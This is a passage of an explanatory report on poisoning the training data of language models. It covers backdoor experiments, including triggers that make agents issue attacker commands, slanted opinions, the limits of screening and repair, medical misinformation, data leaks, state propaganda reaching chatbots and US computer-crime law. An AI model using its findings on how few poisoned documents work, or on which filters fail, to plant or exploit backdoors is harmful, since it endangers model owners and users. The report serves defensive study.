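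Halder and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the losses are smooth and the model has reached a minimum of the loss. The exponents in their real models were not whole numbers, so real pretraining must break one of these assumptions. They tentatively suggest that training stops while some combinations of weights are still far from settled.

This result is compatible with the one about 250 documents. Corrupted text of this kind affects how the model handles ordinary language, which the model also learns from clean text, so adding clean text weakens the effect. A rare trigger appears in almost no clean text, so adding more does little to weaken the backdoor. A large training set therefore gives its owner some protection against crude sabotage, even if it gives none against a simple backdoor.

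### Slanted opinions and later training

Poison that slants a model's opinions also competes with the clean data, which may contain plenty of text about the same subject. Graf and colleagues tested such poison on five models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. For each pair of rival companies, they wrote 60 short questions and answers, using 40 for training and 20 for testing. Unpoisoned models favoured the chosen company in 52% to 55% of comparisons. When slanted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, that figure rose by about 19 to 21 percentage points at every model size.

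Graf and colleagues report their results by poisoning rate, but the amount of poison explains them better. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same poisoning rate, larger models received more poison. At a rate of 0.01%, the smallest model was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and its preference shifted by 9.5 points. At 0.001%, a tenth of that rate, the largest model was trained on about 520,000, and its preference shifted by a similar 11.2 points. The comparison is rough because the models also differ in size, and the 40 short poisoned texts must have been repeated many times to reach these totals.

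Most of the shift disappeared when the team instruction-tuned the models, that is, fine-tuned them on unpoisoned examples of helpful answers to requests. The table gives the results for the 0.1% rate, with shifts in percentage points.

| Model size | Shift after pretraining | Shift after instruction tuning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
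| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The two largest models kept less than 15% of the effect at this rate. At the lower rates, the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept between 18% and 21%, but its final shift was only two or three points. The test used only three pairs of companies, so differences that small may be noise. The general decline with size is clearer, and it suggests that a slanted comment campaign would have less effect on a finished chatbot than on the raw model it was built from.

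A single comment about a surgeon is far less poison than any of these experiments used. However, all three pairs of companies are famous. A false claim about a person whom the rest of the training set hardly mentions would compete with less other text, and none of the experiments tested that case.

Other kinds of poison vary in how well they survive later training. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the gibberish backdoor survived both instruction tuning and later training on people's preferences between answers, even at a poisoning rate of 0.001%. A backdoor meant to switch off the model's safety rules did not survive. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor planted during fine-tuning in a model with 1.7 billion parameters worked more than 90% of the time until clean preference training deactivated it.

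Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 models through this kind of training, so their main result applies only to raw models. They did fine-tune their poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, which reduced the German backdoor's success rate almost to zero. This was an easy test for the defender because the new examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour, whereas a real owner would rarely know which behaviour to correct.

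### Harmful behaviour took far more documents

Souly and colleagues planted only two behaviours during pretraining, gibberish and unexpected German, and both are nuisances. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026, tested a dangerous behaviour in an agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands on the user's computer. The backdoor made the agent issue a command that would let the attacker run any program on that computer.

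The team pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then trained each model on clean data to act as an agent. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest model produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts. On a single attempt, it produced the command 50.9% of the time on average. With the other trigger, the figures were 10.5% and 1.8%.

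The backdoor was stronger in larger models, the opposite of what Graf and colleagues found for slanted opinions after instruction tuning. With the more effective trigger, success over 32 attempts rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle model and 92.7% in the largest. All three models were small, but the trend gives no reason to expect that size alone would protect a commercial model.

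The attack also needed much more poison than the gibberish backdoor. A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. The backdoor never worked in the five runs that used 250 documents, which covered all three model sizes. With 2,500 documents, one run of the largest model produced the harmful command for 1.4% of prompts.

A fixed number of documents also didn't give a constant result. With 50,000 documents and the weaker trigger, the success rate was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. Chance may explain much of this variation, because the team ran each of these tests only once. When they repeated the main experiment three times with the largest model and the same trigger, the results ranged from 3.8% to 20%. The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple behaviour, so an owner can't use it as a threshold for every kind of backdoor.

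### Poisoning the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning sets are so small that a handful of examples can be a noticeable share. Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, this time planting a harmful behaviour. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to comply with dangerous requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

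They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the German backdoor work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. According to a curve they fitted to these results, keeping the success rate at 80% while the dataset grows a hundredfold takes only about 17% more poisoned examples. They warn that other curves could fit the same data, so the precise figure matters less than how slowly the requirement grows.

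*PoisonForge* tested 12 open models with between 2 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones to make a model mention a chosen name, place, animal or year whenever it did a certain writing task. For 11 of the 12 models, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in the most favourable of 16 settings. The average success rate over all models and settings was 38.8%. On unrelated tasks, the planted content appeared in about 0.5% of answers.

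These averages come from one task, writing a poem from a title. On two tasks that gave the model more material to work from, the average success rate fell to 22% and 12%. Model size made almost no difference. *PoisonForge* can't show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters, because nearly all its runs used the same 10 poisoned examples and 1,000 clean ones. Each model also trained on every example, poisoned and clean, six times.

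The poisoning's success rate depended heavily on how the owner trained the model. Most of the runs used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% when the researchers updated all the weights. They attribute the difference to LoRA concentrating the poison's influence in fewer weights.

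The difference reported in *PoisonForge* may be due as much to the learning rate (the size of each training step) as to LoRA. The LoRA runs used a learning rate ten times higher than the full runs did. Souly and colleagues found that the learning rate alone can greatly change how many poisoned examples are needed. When they lowered the learning-rate setting for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 16 to 1, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90.

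### Larger models

Tests on larger models add poison to models that someone else has already pretrained. *ToxScreen* (2026) planted several kinds of backdoor in models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters and found no consistent relationship between a model's size and how well the backdoors worked. A backdoor that made models misclassify text worked almost every time at 1 and 4 billion parameters and was still strong at 70 billion, but it mostly failed in Llama-3.1-8B. Another, which changed the sentiment of the model's answers, worked at several smaller sizes and failed completely at 7 and 70 billion.

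The largest models in any published test of pretraining poisoning still appear to be the 13-billion-parameter models of Souly and colleagues. The 520-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier would be 40 times larger and would train on about 11 trillion tokens. In that much text, 250 documents would make up about 0.000004%, roughly 42 times less than the smallest share known to work. Anthropic acknowledges that the pattern may not continue at larger sizes. A direct test would require pretraining a model of that size with poison in its data, which few organisations could afford.

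## Harm to model owners, users and others

The threat of poisoning costs model owners money even if nobody attacks. Owners can't tell which documents a stranger has planted, so they have to screen everything they train on, and screening removes legitimate text along with poisoned text.

### Screening the data

Content hashes are the easiest check to run, but they detect only changes made after the hash was computed. They will miss a planted comment that was already on the page.

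Provenance records fill part of this gap. They log where each example came from, when the developer collected it and who handled it, so the owner can drop a source that turns out to be bad. The developers of TildeOpen, a model for smaller European languages, went further and treated a whole class of sources as suspect. They screened Russian-language text for state propaganda, partly by topic, and believed that no language-model developer had done this before (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026). A topic filter may also remove honest Russian writing on the same subjects. Provenance records can also mislead. A comment under a respected newspaper's article comes from the newspaper's web address, so the log may not show that a stranger wrote it.

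Filters examine the text or images themselves. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* warns that they would have to catch almost every poisoned document. Suppose an attacker gets 10,000 poisoned documents into a crawl. A filter that catches 97% of them leaves 300, more than the 250 that planted a simple backdoor in Anthropic's experiments. To leave fewer than 100, it would have to catch more than 99%.

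A developer can raise a filter's recall by making it flag more documents, but clean documents vastly outnumber poisoned ones. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of the clean documents in a crawl of a billion, the owner throws away about 10 million clean documents to remove fewer than 10,000 poisoned ones. Over-filtering is a known problem. *SAGE* (2026) describes an evaluation of five ways to pick out the clean images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. None was precise enough, and several did worse than random selection against at least one attack.

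Filters can do better when they have verified clean examples for comparison. Some methods need only 100, but one uses 20% of the training data by default, which is 10,000 images for CIFAR-10 and would be impossible to verify by hand for a web crawl. That method's accuracy falls from roughly 0.9 to 0.7 as the share shrinks towards 0.5%.

Filters for captioned images can also miss poisoning because they score each image-caption pair separately, according to *TraceGuard* (2026). The poisoning depends on the combined effect of many examples, so each one may look clean. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues found poison that survives data filtering, and they recommend that owners also audit the trained model.

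### Discovering that something is wrong

The routine tests that owners run before release mostly measure general ability, which a careful poisoner leaves intact. The roughly 800 backdoored models in *ToxScreen* scored within about 2.5% of clean models on average across four common tests. Scores on one of the four, a test of truthfulness, moved by up to 10%. They fell in models whose backdoor disabled refusals and rose in models whose backdoor changed the tone of answers.

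An owner could watch for shifts like these, but the researchers measured them against matching clean models that they had trained for the purpose. An owner who suspects that their training set has been poisoned may have no clean model to compare with.

*ToxScreen* also tested whether an auditor could find the trigger itself. The auditor had the model's weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but didn't have the training data. The best method was brute force, which inserted each of about 24,000 candidate tokens into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. This required about 3.6 million prompts for one behaviour in one model. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used gradients to search for the trigger never found it.

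These figures overstate an auditor's chances of finding a trigger, because the researchers had put the real one on the list of candidates. In practice, nobody can list every possible phrase of several words. Some models were also so easy to mislead that almost any token worked. In one of them, 97% of the random candidates made the model label harmful prompts as safe, so ranking first did not set the real trigger apart. Another kind of backdoor made the model speak negatively about one famous person whenever that person came up. It had no special token to find, so only an auditor who already suspected the target would know to check.

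*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* points out that a method built for one kind of backdoor often misses others, so an owner would need several kinds of test.

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, estimate that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to discover poisoning, and sometimes years. They drew on 41 security studies and eight scenarios. The scenarios are hypothetical, so the estimate is an informed judgement rather than a measurement.

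In one example, an insider adds about 250 images to a training set of a million, and a radiology system begins to miss early lung cancers in some groups of patients. The errors look like inequalities that already exist in health care, so nobody investigates until a review years later. Abtahi and colleagues propose running models from several vendors side by side and having staff investigate when their outputs differ. They have not tested the idea, and it could fail if all the vendors trained on the same poisoned data.

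### Tracing the cause

An owner who has noticed a fault still has to find the training examples that caused it. One way is to search the training set for text that shows the same behaviour. Gibberish after a strange phrase should be easy to find this way. A few hundred planted comments praising one aircraft maker's safety record would be much harder to pick out, because honest people write such comments too.

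Privacy rules can slow the search for poisoned data. Abtahi and colleagues note that American and European privacy law may restrict comparisons of patient records across hospitals, which investigators might need to see a pattern. In federated learning, several hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records, so no hospital can inspect the others' data and it is hard to tell which one supplied the poisoned data.

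An investigation produces useful evidence in the form of examples confirmed to be poisoned or clean. *SAGE* argues that existing defences waste half of this evidence because they use only one kind.

### Repairing the model

The cheapest way to repair a poisoned model is to train it further on clean data, which nearly erased the German-language backdoor described earlier and weakened slanted opinions about companies. But the backdoors in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* survived three further stages of clean training, which used, in order, sample answers, preferences between answers, and rewards for results that a program could check. An owner who doesn't know the trigger also can't confirm that the extra training worked.

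*ToxScreen* tested whether removing components from a model would also remove its backdoor. Removing half of certain components lowered the success rate of backdoors that disabled refusals from about 21% to between 7% and 10%, but the models kept only about three-quarters of their score on a test of general knowledge. When the researchers removed 90% of the components, backdoors that changed the tone of answers worked more often than before, even though the models' knowledge scores had fallen to the level of guessing.

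*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* tested another repair method on a backdoor in the embedding layer, the part of a model that turns tokens into numbers. The method made a large difference in only two of nine cases.

The last resort is to train a new model from scratch. Further training on clean data sometimes repairs a poisoned model, but only a full retrain gets rid of the old weights entirely. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), therefore goes too far in calling a full and "extremely expensive" retrain the only fix for poisoned weights. Before retraining, the owner has to find and remove the poisoned data, or the new model will learn from it too.

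An owner can also limit the damage without changing the model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends checking an agent's commands before they run, giving it only the access it needs, and asking a person to approve risky operations. These measures work whatever the trigger is, because a command can't do harm until it runs. They don't help when a chatbot gives false medical advice, because no command runs.

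### Answering to customers

A fault in one company's model can carry over into the products that other companies have built on it. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that poisoning a single medical model at its vendor could affect 50 to 200 institutions at once. Each would want to know which past answers were wrong, but the vendor might be unable to tell them because poisoned output looks like any other output. A hospital might then have to review months of scans by hand.

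A repaired model will probably differ from the old one in small ways unrelated to the poison, so customers have to test their products again. The owner loses business and staff time, in addition to any compensation it legally owes customers.

### False medical answers

Users are harmed in a different way, and this harm is hardest to dismiss in medicine. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues planted medical misinformation in a copy of The Pile, a public training set for language models. They chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile mentioned these 60 topics more than 14 million times, in about 4.5% of its documents.

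The team used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to write convincing false articles. They replaced 0.5% or 1% of the text on one of the three fields with these articles and trained models on the result. The models gave more harmful answers about the poisoned topics and, according to the technology site TechSpot, about medical subjects the team had not poisoned.

In their smallest test, Alber and colleagues replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with misinformation about vaccines. They report, in a passage quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, that this increased harmful content by 4.8% and took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. That figure includes mistakes a clean model would also make, so the 4.8% increase better measures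 the poison's effect.

The $5 covers only writing the articles. The researchers swapped them into their own copy of the dataset, while an outsider would have to publish them, have crawlers collect them and get them past filters. The researchers also estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text, would need 40,000 articles costing less than $100. This assumes that the attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the training data. That is plausible for medical claims, which compete with a great deal of accurate text, but the researchers extrapolated from much less training data.

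The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital that chose a model by its scores would have had no warning. Instruction tuning and prompt changes did not repair them. Alber and colleagues had more success with a program that checks each answer against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical terms. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines that share with the share of alarms that were correct, was 85.7%, which implies that about one alarm in five was false. The program also depends on the graph being complete and current, which is hard to guarantee for new treatments.

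### Leaks of private data

Poisoning can also expose the private information of people whose records are in the training set. Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, tested an attacker who can add examples to a training set but can't see its private records or touch the training code. The attacker knows only the format of the records, such as a form with a space for a Social Security number. The poisoned language models revealed up to 86% of the targeted secrets, and models that handle both images and text revealed up to 83%. The models' overall quality held up, so the owner would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

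This is a laboratory result, and the attacker must be able to add data to a training set that also contains private records. A dishonest member of a group of hospitals that train a model together might have that access, but someone posting comments on news sites rarely would.

The standard defence is differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the weights during training, partly by adding random noise. It stopped the models from stating the secrets directly, but Al Mamun and colleagues could still recover them by another method. Adding enough noise to prevent this made the models much less useful.

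### Why users cannot consent

People can consent to a risk only if they know about it, and a chatbot's users have almost no way to learn that its training data was poisoned. A false claim about a vaccine reads as fluently as a true one, and few companies disclose their training data. Nor can a company warn its users about poisoning it hasn't discovered.

Many chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. A user who accepts that notice has accepted accidental errors but hasn't agreed to let a stranger choose the errors. Some of the people affected never see a notice. A patient may not know that a hospital used a model to read a scan, and the surgeon from the earlier example may never have opened the chatbot that repeats a lie about her.

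A false answer is easier to check when it comes from live search than from the model's weights, because the chatbot can link to the page it used. An answer from the weights has no such link, and even the developer may be unable to identify the training documents behind it.

### The people who clean up

Wikipedia's volunteers have to undo a false edit whether or not it reaches a snapshot. Comment campaigns would create far more work. At the rates Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to post roughly 6,500 comments to get 250 poisoned documents into a training set. More than 6,000 of them would clutter other people's websites without ever reaching a model. If moderators needed one minute to find and delete each comment, removing them all would take more than 100 hours.

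Deleting a poisoned comment may not help the model owner, because a copy stays in the archive if the crawler has already visited. Poisoning harms site owners, volunteers and readers even when the attack on the model fails.

### Languages with little text online

The same number of planted documents makes up a larger share of a small collection, so speakers of languages with little text online are less protected from attacks that depend on the poisoned share. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state outlets supply as much as 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur. The figure indicates how much of a small language's text one kind of publisher can supply, although ordinary state media isn't data poisoning in itself.

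State control affects Chinese training data even though Chinese has plenty of text online. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, matched 3.1 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training set, to material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. These made up 1.64% of the Chinese documents overall and up to 24% of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions. The team then further pretrained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time.

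Filtering out poisoned training data can also harm the people it is meant to protect if their language has little text available. A developer who filters English text too heavily can usually find more, but filtering a language with little text as heavily may leave the model too poor in that language to use.

### Later models trained on the same data

Poison in a public dataset can reach every developer who downloads it. When one developer finds the poison and retrains, the others still have it. A maintainer who publishes a corrected version can't recall the old copies. DFRLab considers small developers and makers of open models the most exposed, because they rely more on public crawls and are less likely to filter them rigorously.

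A false claim that poisons one company's model could also spread to another's, because people publish chatbots' answers on the web, where crawlers can collect them for later training sets. This could happen long after the claim's author had deleted the original page.

### Evidence from deployed systems

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an outsider harming a commercial language model's users by deliberately poisoning its training data. Microsoft's Tay chatbot might have been one, but the company never explained how the attack worked. The hot-dog hoax fooled commercial chatbots through live search rather than their training data. Poisoning is hard to detect, so some cases may have gone unnoticed or undisclosed.

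The most serious suspected campaign is the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* describes the network's apparent main aim as flooding training data instead of reaching human readers, a tactic researchers call "LLM grooming". If that is the aim, the network is attempting large-scale data poisoning. Most of the evidence about Russian propaganda in chatbots concerns live search, so it does not show whether the attempt has worked.

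Four investigations from 2026 show the range of results. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited research centre, examined AI search assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models on topics with little mainstream coverage. The think tank Demos looked for claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions; InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) summarises Demos's findings in Ukrainian. The largest investigation, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), put 6,000 questions about Ukraine to five models.

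| Investigation | Answers | Main result | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 18,263 | Sources owned or influenced by hostile states cited in 34.6% of Russian answers, 9.8% of English and 4.0% of Latvian | Live search |
| GDI | 256 | Contested or false Kremlin-aligned claims repeated in about 70% | Live search |
| Demos, as summarised by InternetUA | 3,000 | The organisation's claims supported or amplified in about one in six | Live search |
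| Greene and Shapiro | Nearly 90,000 | Kremlin narratives matched in less than 10%, even for questions based on propaganda | Not separated |

The choice of questions explains much of the difference. GDI deliberately chose subjects on which a search finds few reliable pages, so its 70% is close to the worst case. Greene and Shapiro asked many more questions, and they criticise earlier audits for overstating the problem based on a few. Their figure is a better guide to what people usually get when they ask about the war.

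The Latvian study measured citations, and the answers themselves were generally factual. Most of the hostile citations were to official Russian media and institutions, and only 1% were to the Pravda network. Citations of hostile sources didn't rise before the vote, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame how the assistants choose sources rather than a coordinated campaign. Answers in Latvian cited hostile sources least, even though Latvian is a much smaller language than Russian, so the risk also depends on how much a hostile state publishes in a language.

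Chatbots can also pass on propaganda when nobody has tried to manipulate them. Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots gave users content from RT and Sputnik, Russian outlets that the EU has blocked, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). A company can address this by blocking the sites from its search results, which is far cheaper than repairing a model.

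DFRLab looked for propaganda in training data. By November 2025, Common Crawl had archived about 40,000 pages from the English-language Pravda site, up from 37 a year earlier. A single monthly release of the archive holds about 2 billion pages, so the Pravda pages are a tiny share, and developers may filter them out. DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned from these pages because it used a 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, whose training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles appeared.

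The investigators tested older propaganda instead, giving the model the first sentence of an article to see whether it would produce the rest. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 RT article that made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The reproduction is good evidence that the text was in the training data but weaker evidence of harm, because a model that can complete an article may still reject its claims when a user asks about them.

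Other campaigns had less effect. Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 pages from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but the model reproduced none of the site's text in DFRLab's tests. Common Crawl also archived many pages from Glassbridge, a network that spreads Chinese state media, but it did not capture their text, for the same technical reason that it misses the text of most advertisements.

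Waight and colleagues have stronger evidence that state-controlled text affects commercial models through training. When the researchers supplied the first half of distinctive phrases from Chinese state media, the models completed 3% to 10% of them, at least as often as they completed ordinary web text. Nine people compared the models' Chinese and English answers without knowing which was which, and rated the Chinese answer more favourable to China's institutions and leaders in 75.3% of comparisons.

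The comparison between languages can't prove that training data caused the difference, although the Llama 2 experiment makes it a likely explanation. The comparison also doesn't show that anyone in the Chinese government meant to change a chatbot, since the state controlled its media long before chatbots existed. Waight and colleagues warn that governments now have a stronger incentive to use their control of the media to influence chatbots.

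## Computer crime law in the United States

Apparently, no American prosecutor has charged anyone with poisoning an AI system's training data, and no court has ruled on whether it is a crime. The closest fit is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. Congress passed it in 1986, twenty years before the first known poisoning attack, and aimed it at people who break into computers. Someone who posts a false comment for a crawler to collect doesn't break into anything, but the comment may change a program on somebody else's computer.

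### The access offence and the damage offence

Section 1030(a)(2) of the CFAA applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds the access they have, and obtains information by doing so. For example, a stranger who logs in to a company's server with a stolen password and reads its files commits this offence.

Section 1030(a)(5)(A) applies to anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer without authorisation. A common example is a denial-of-service attack, which sends a website so much traffic that it stops working. The attacker doesn't have to log in or obtain any information from the site.

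The Act defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system ...". Availability means that people can use the data or system, and integrity means that nobody has corrupted it. A poisoned model usually stays available, so a prosecutor would have to show that the poison impaired its integrity. The term "protected computer" covers practically every computer connected to the internet, so whether a computer is protected would rarely be in dispute.

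*Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) gives the maximum sentence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as 20 years in prison, for repeat offences or those that threaten death or injury. It also states that liability in most cases requires serious consequences, such as $5,000 of damage or a threat to public safety. Since Congress amended the Act in 2008, however, prosecutors have been able to charge the damage offence as a misdemeanour without proving such consequences. Those consequences can still make the offence a felony, and a private claimant must show one of several listed harms. Investigating the poisoning and retraining the model could easily cost its owner more than $5,000.

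### Poisoning through a feedback channel

*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) applies both offences to eight kinds of attack on machine-learning systems. In its poisoning example, the attacker is a legitimate user of an online service that retrains on user feedback, as a spam filter does when someone reports a wrongly sorted message. The attacker has accepted terms of service, based on Google's, that forbid interfering with the service.

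Federal appeals courts disagreed at the time about what it meant to exceed authorised access. Courts covering New York and California read the phrase to apply only to users who got past a technical barrier to reach information closed to them. Courts covering Texas, Illinois and Massachusetts, among other states, also included people who used their access for an improper purpose, which usually meant breaking a policy or terms of service.

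| Offence | Did the poisoner commit it? | Reasoning of Siva Kumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Access, narrow reading | Probably not | The user got past no technical barrier |
| Access, broad reading | Possibly | Poisoning arguably disrupts the service, which the terms forbid |
| Damage | Yes, prima facie | The user sent commands that impaired the system's integrity |

A prima facie violation is one where the known facts satisfy the offence unless the defendant can answer them. To establish one, Siva Kumar and colleagues argue that the user's input probably counts as "code" or "commands". This argument is unnecessary because the Act also lists "information", which plainly includes ordinary text.

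Their account of damage is weaker. They find no damage when an attacker disguises an input so that a model misclassifies it, because the model is unimpaired. But they find damage when an attacker uses special inputs to make a model do a different job, such as making an image classifier count squares. Neither attack changes the model's weights, so it is hard to see why only the second impairs its integrity. The case for calling poisoning damage is stronger, because poisoning changes the weights and the change lasts.

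### How Van Buren narrowed the access offence

In *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court settled the disagreement about improper purposes. Nathan Van Buren, a police officer in Georgia, took money to search a police database he was entitled to use, in what turned out to be an FBI sting. In June 2021 the Court ruled six to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access. People exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, and Van Buren was allowed to look up the record he sold, so his reason for looking it up didn't matter.

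A user who is allowed to submit feedback therefore doesn't commit the access offence merely because that feedback is dishonest. Siva Kumar and colleagues had predicted a narrow ruling and thought it would improve security. They argued that terms of service mostly deter honest researchers, who read them, and that companies unable to rely on such terms would have more reason to build technical protections.

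The ruling leaves some room for argument about terms of service. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, describes the Court's "gates up-or-down" test as depending on whether a technological gate blocks the user. But in a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether a contract can also close a gate. A rule that bars a user from part of a service might still count as a closed gate, while a rule about what the user may do with permitted access probably would not.

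Ignoring a direct order to stay away is more serious than breaking a general rule. Calo and colleagues describe a case in which Facebook told the company Power Ventures to stop sending automated messages to Facebook users. Power Ventures continued, and an appeals court found that it had violated the CFAA. The same argument could apply to a forum user who posts poisoned data after being banned from the site.

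Kilovaty also argues that prompt injection, which he defines as writing a prompt to get around a model's content restrictions, is unauthorised access because the restrictions are code-based. A prosecutor might try to extend this argument to text that gets past a developer's data filters. The extension is weak because the writer doesn't gain entry to the developer's computer or get any information from it. Kilovaty cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr's distinction between a real barrier and a "speed bump". A filter that scores web pages for writing quality is closer to a speed bump, because it isn't meant to keep intruders out.

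*Van Buren* did not narrow the damage offence in the same way, because that offence doesn't contain the phrase the Court interpreted, "exceeds authorized access". In an earlier case, *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), a union directed floods of calls and emails at a housebuilder. The appeals court rejected the company's access claim because any member of the public could contact its offices, but it let the damage claim proceed because the flood had reduced the company's ability to use its systems. Someone who posts poisoned text through an open comment form may similarly have a good defence to an access charge but not to a damage charge.

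### Whether tricking a system is hacking

Calo and colleagues doubt that the legal concept of hacking fits attacks in which nobody breaks into a computer system. They imagine a financial start-up that invites the public to submit examples of behaviour and rate how risky each one is, then uses the ratings to train a credit-scoring model. Some teenagers submit thousands of pictures of skateboarders and rate them all as risk-averse. One of the teenagers, whose social media page is full of skateboarding pictures, gets a loan and doesn't repay it.

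Calo and colleagues argue the case both ways. If the teenagers had broken in and changed the model's view of skateboarding by hand, they would have committed a crime, and they got the same result by planting a false pattern. But the teenagers did only what the start-up had invited them to do. In this they resemble, according to Calo and colleagues, the defendant in *United States v. Kane*, who discovered that pressing a video poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it register a win. The court refused to apply the CFAA because he had not circumvented any security.

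*Kane* helps the teenagers more against an access charge than against a damage charge, because the damage offence doesn't require anyone to circumvent security. Kane also left the machine working as it had before, whereas the teenagers changed how the model scored other people. Siva Kumar and colleagues therefore have the better argument where a company trains directly on what its users submit and the poisoned data measurably changes the model.

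A broad reading of "damage" could also cover conduct that most people would accept. Calo and colleagues doubt that a court could punish someone for altering a stop sign to fool a driverless car and then easily acquit someone who wears makeup to fool a facial-recognition camera. They also worry about researchers, because the CFAA has no research exception, and recommend that Congress add one for work on AI resilience. For now, researchers have to rely on a Justice Department policy against charging good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't bind private claimants.

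### Three ways to plant the same lie

Both papers deal with people who send material to a system that invites it. Most poison from the open web would reach a dataset less directly. Someone who wants chatbots to repeat the lie about the surgeon's licence could break into the non-profit's server and add it to the dataset, post it under a newspaper article, or publish it on their own website for a crawler to find. The table shows how each element of the offences would probably apply.

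| Element | Breaking into the dataset server | Posting on the newspaper's site | Publishing on one's own site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | Yes | No, unless the site has barred the poster | No |
| Causing a transmission | Yes | Yes to the newspaper, arguable for the developer | Arguable |
| Damage | Yes, to the dataset | Arguable, to the model | Arguable, to the model |
| No authorisation for the damage | Clear | Likely | Arguable, because the developer chose to copy the page |
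| Intent to cause damage | Usually easy to infer | Depends on other evidence | Hardest to prove |

The break-in is a crime even if no company trains on the dataset. The intruder would almost certainly see some of the server's files, which counts as obtaining information. A separate offence, section 1030(a)(5)(B), covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation and recklessly damage it, so under it a prosecutor would not have to prove that the intruder meant to cause damage.

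### Who transmits the poison

The newspaper reader sends the comment only to the newspaper, and a crawler copies it later. The owner of a personal website only puts a page on their own server, which sends a copy when a crawler requests one.

The Act covers anyone who knowingly "causes" a transmission, even if they don't send anything themselves. Siva Kumar and colleagues shorten this to "transmitting", which doesn't affect their feedback example but matters a great deal here. A web page that infects its visitors' computers with a virus also does nothing until somebody visits, yet its author clearly causes the virus's transmission.

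Courts have read the transmission element broadly. Calo and colleagues discuss *United States v. Mitra*, in which the defendant jammed a police radio system and the court counted the radio signal as a transmission. They think courts stretch the statute further when public safety is at risk, so a judge might be more willing to apply it if the poisoned model were used to read hospital scans.

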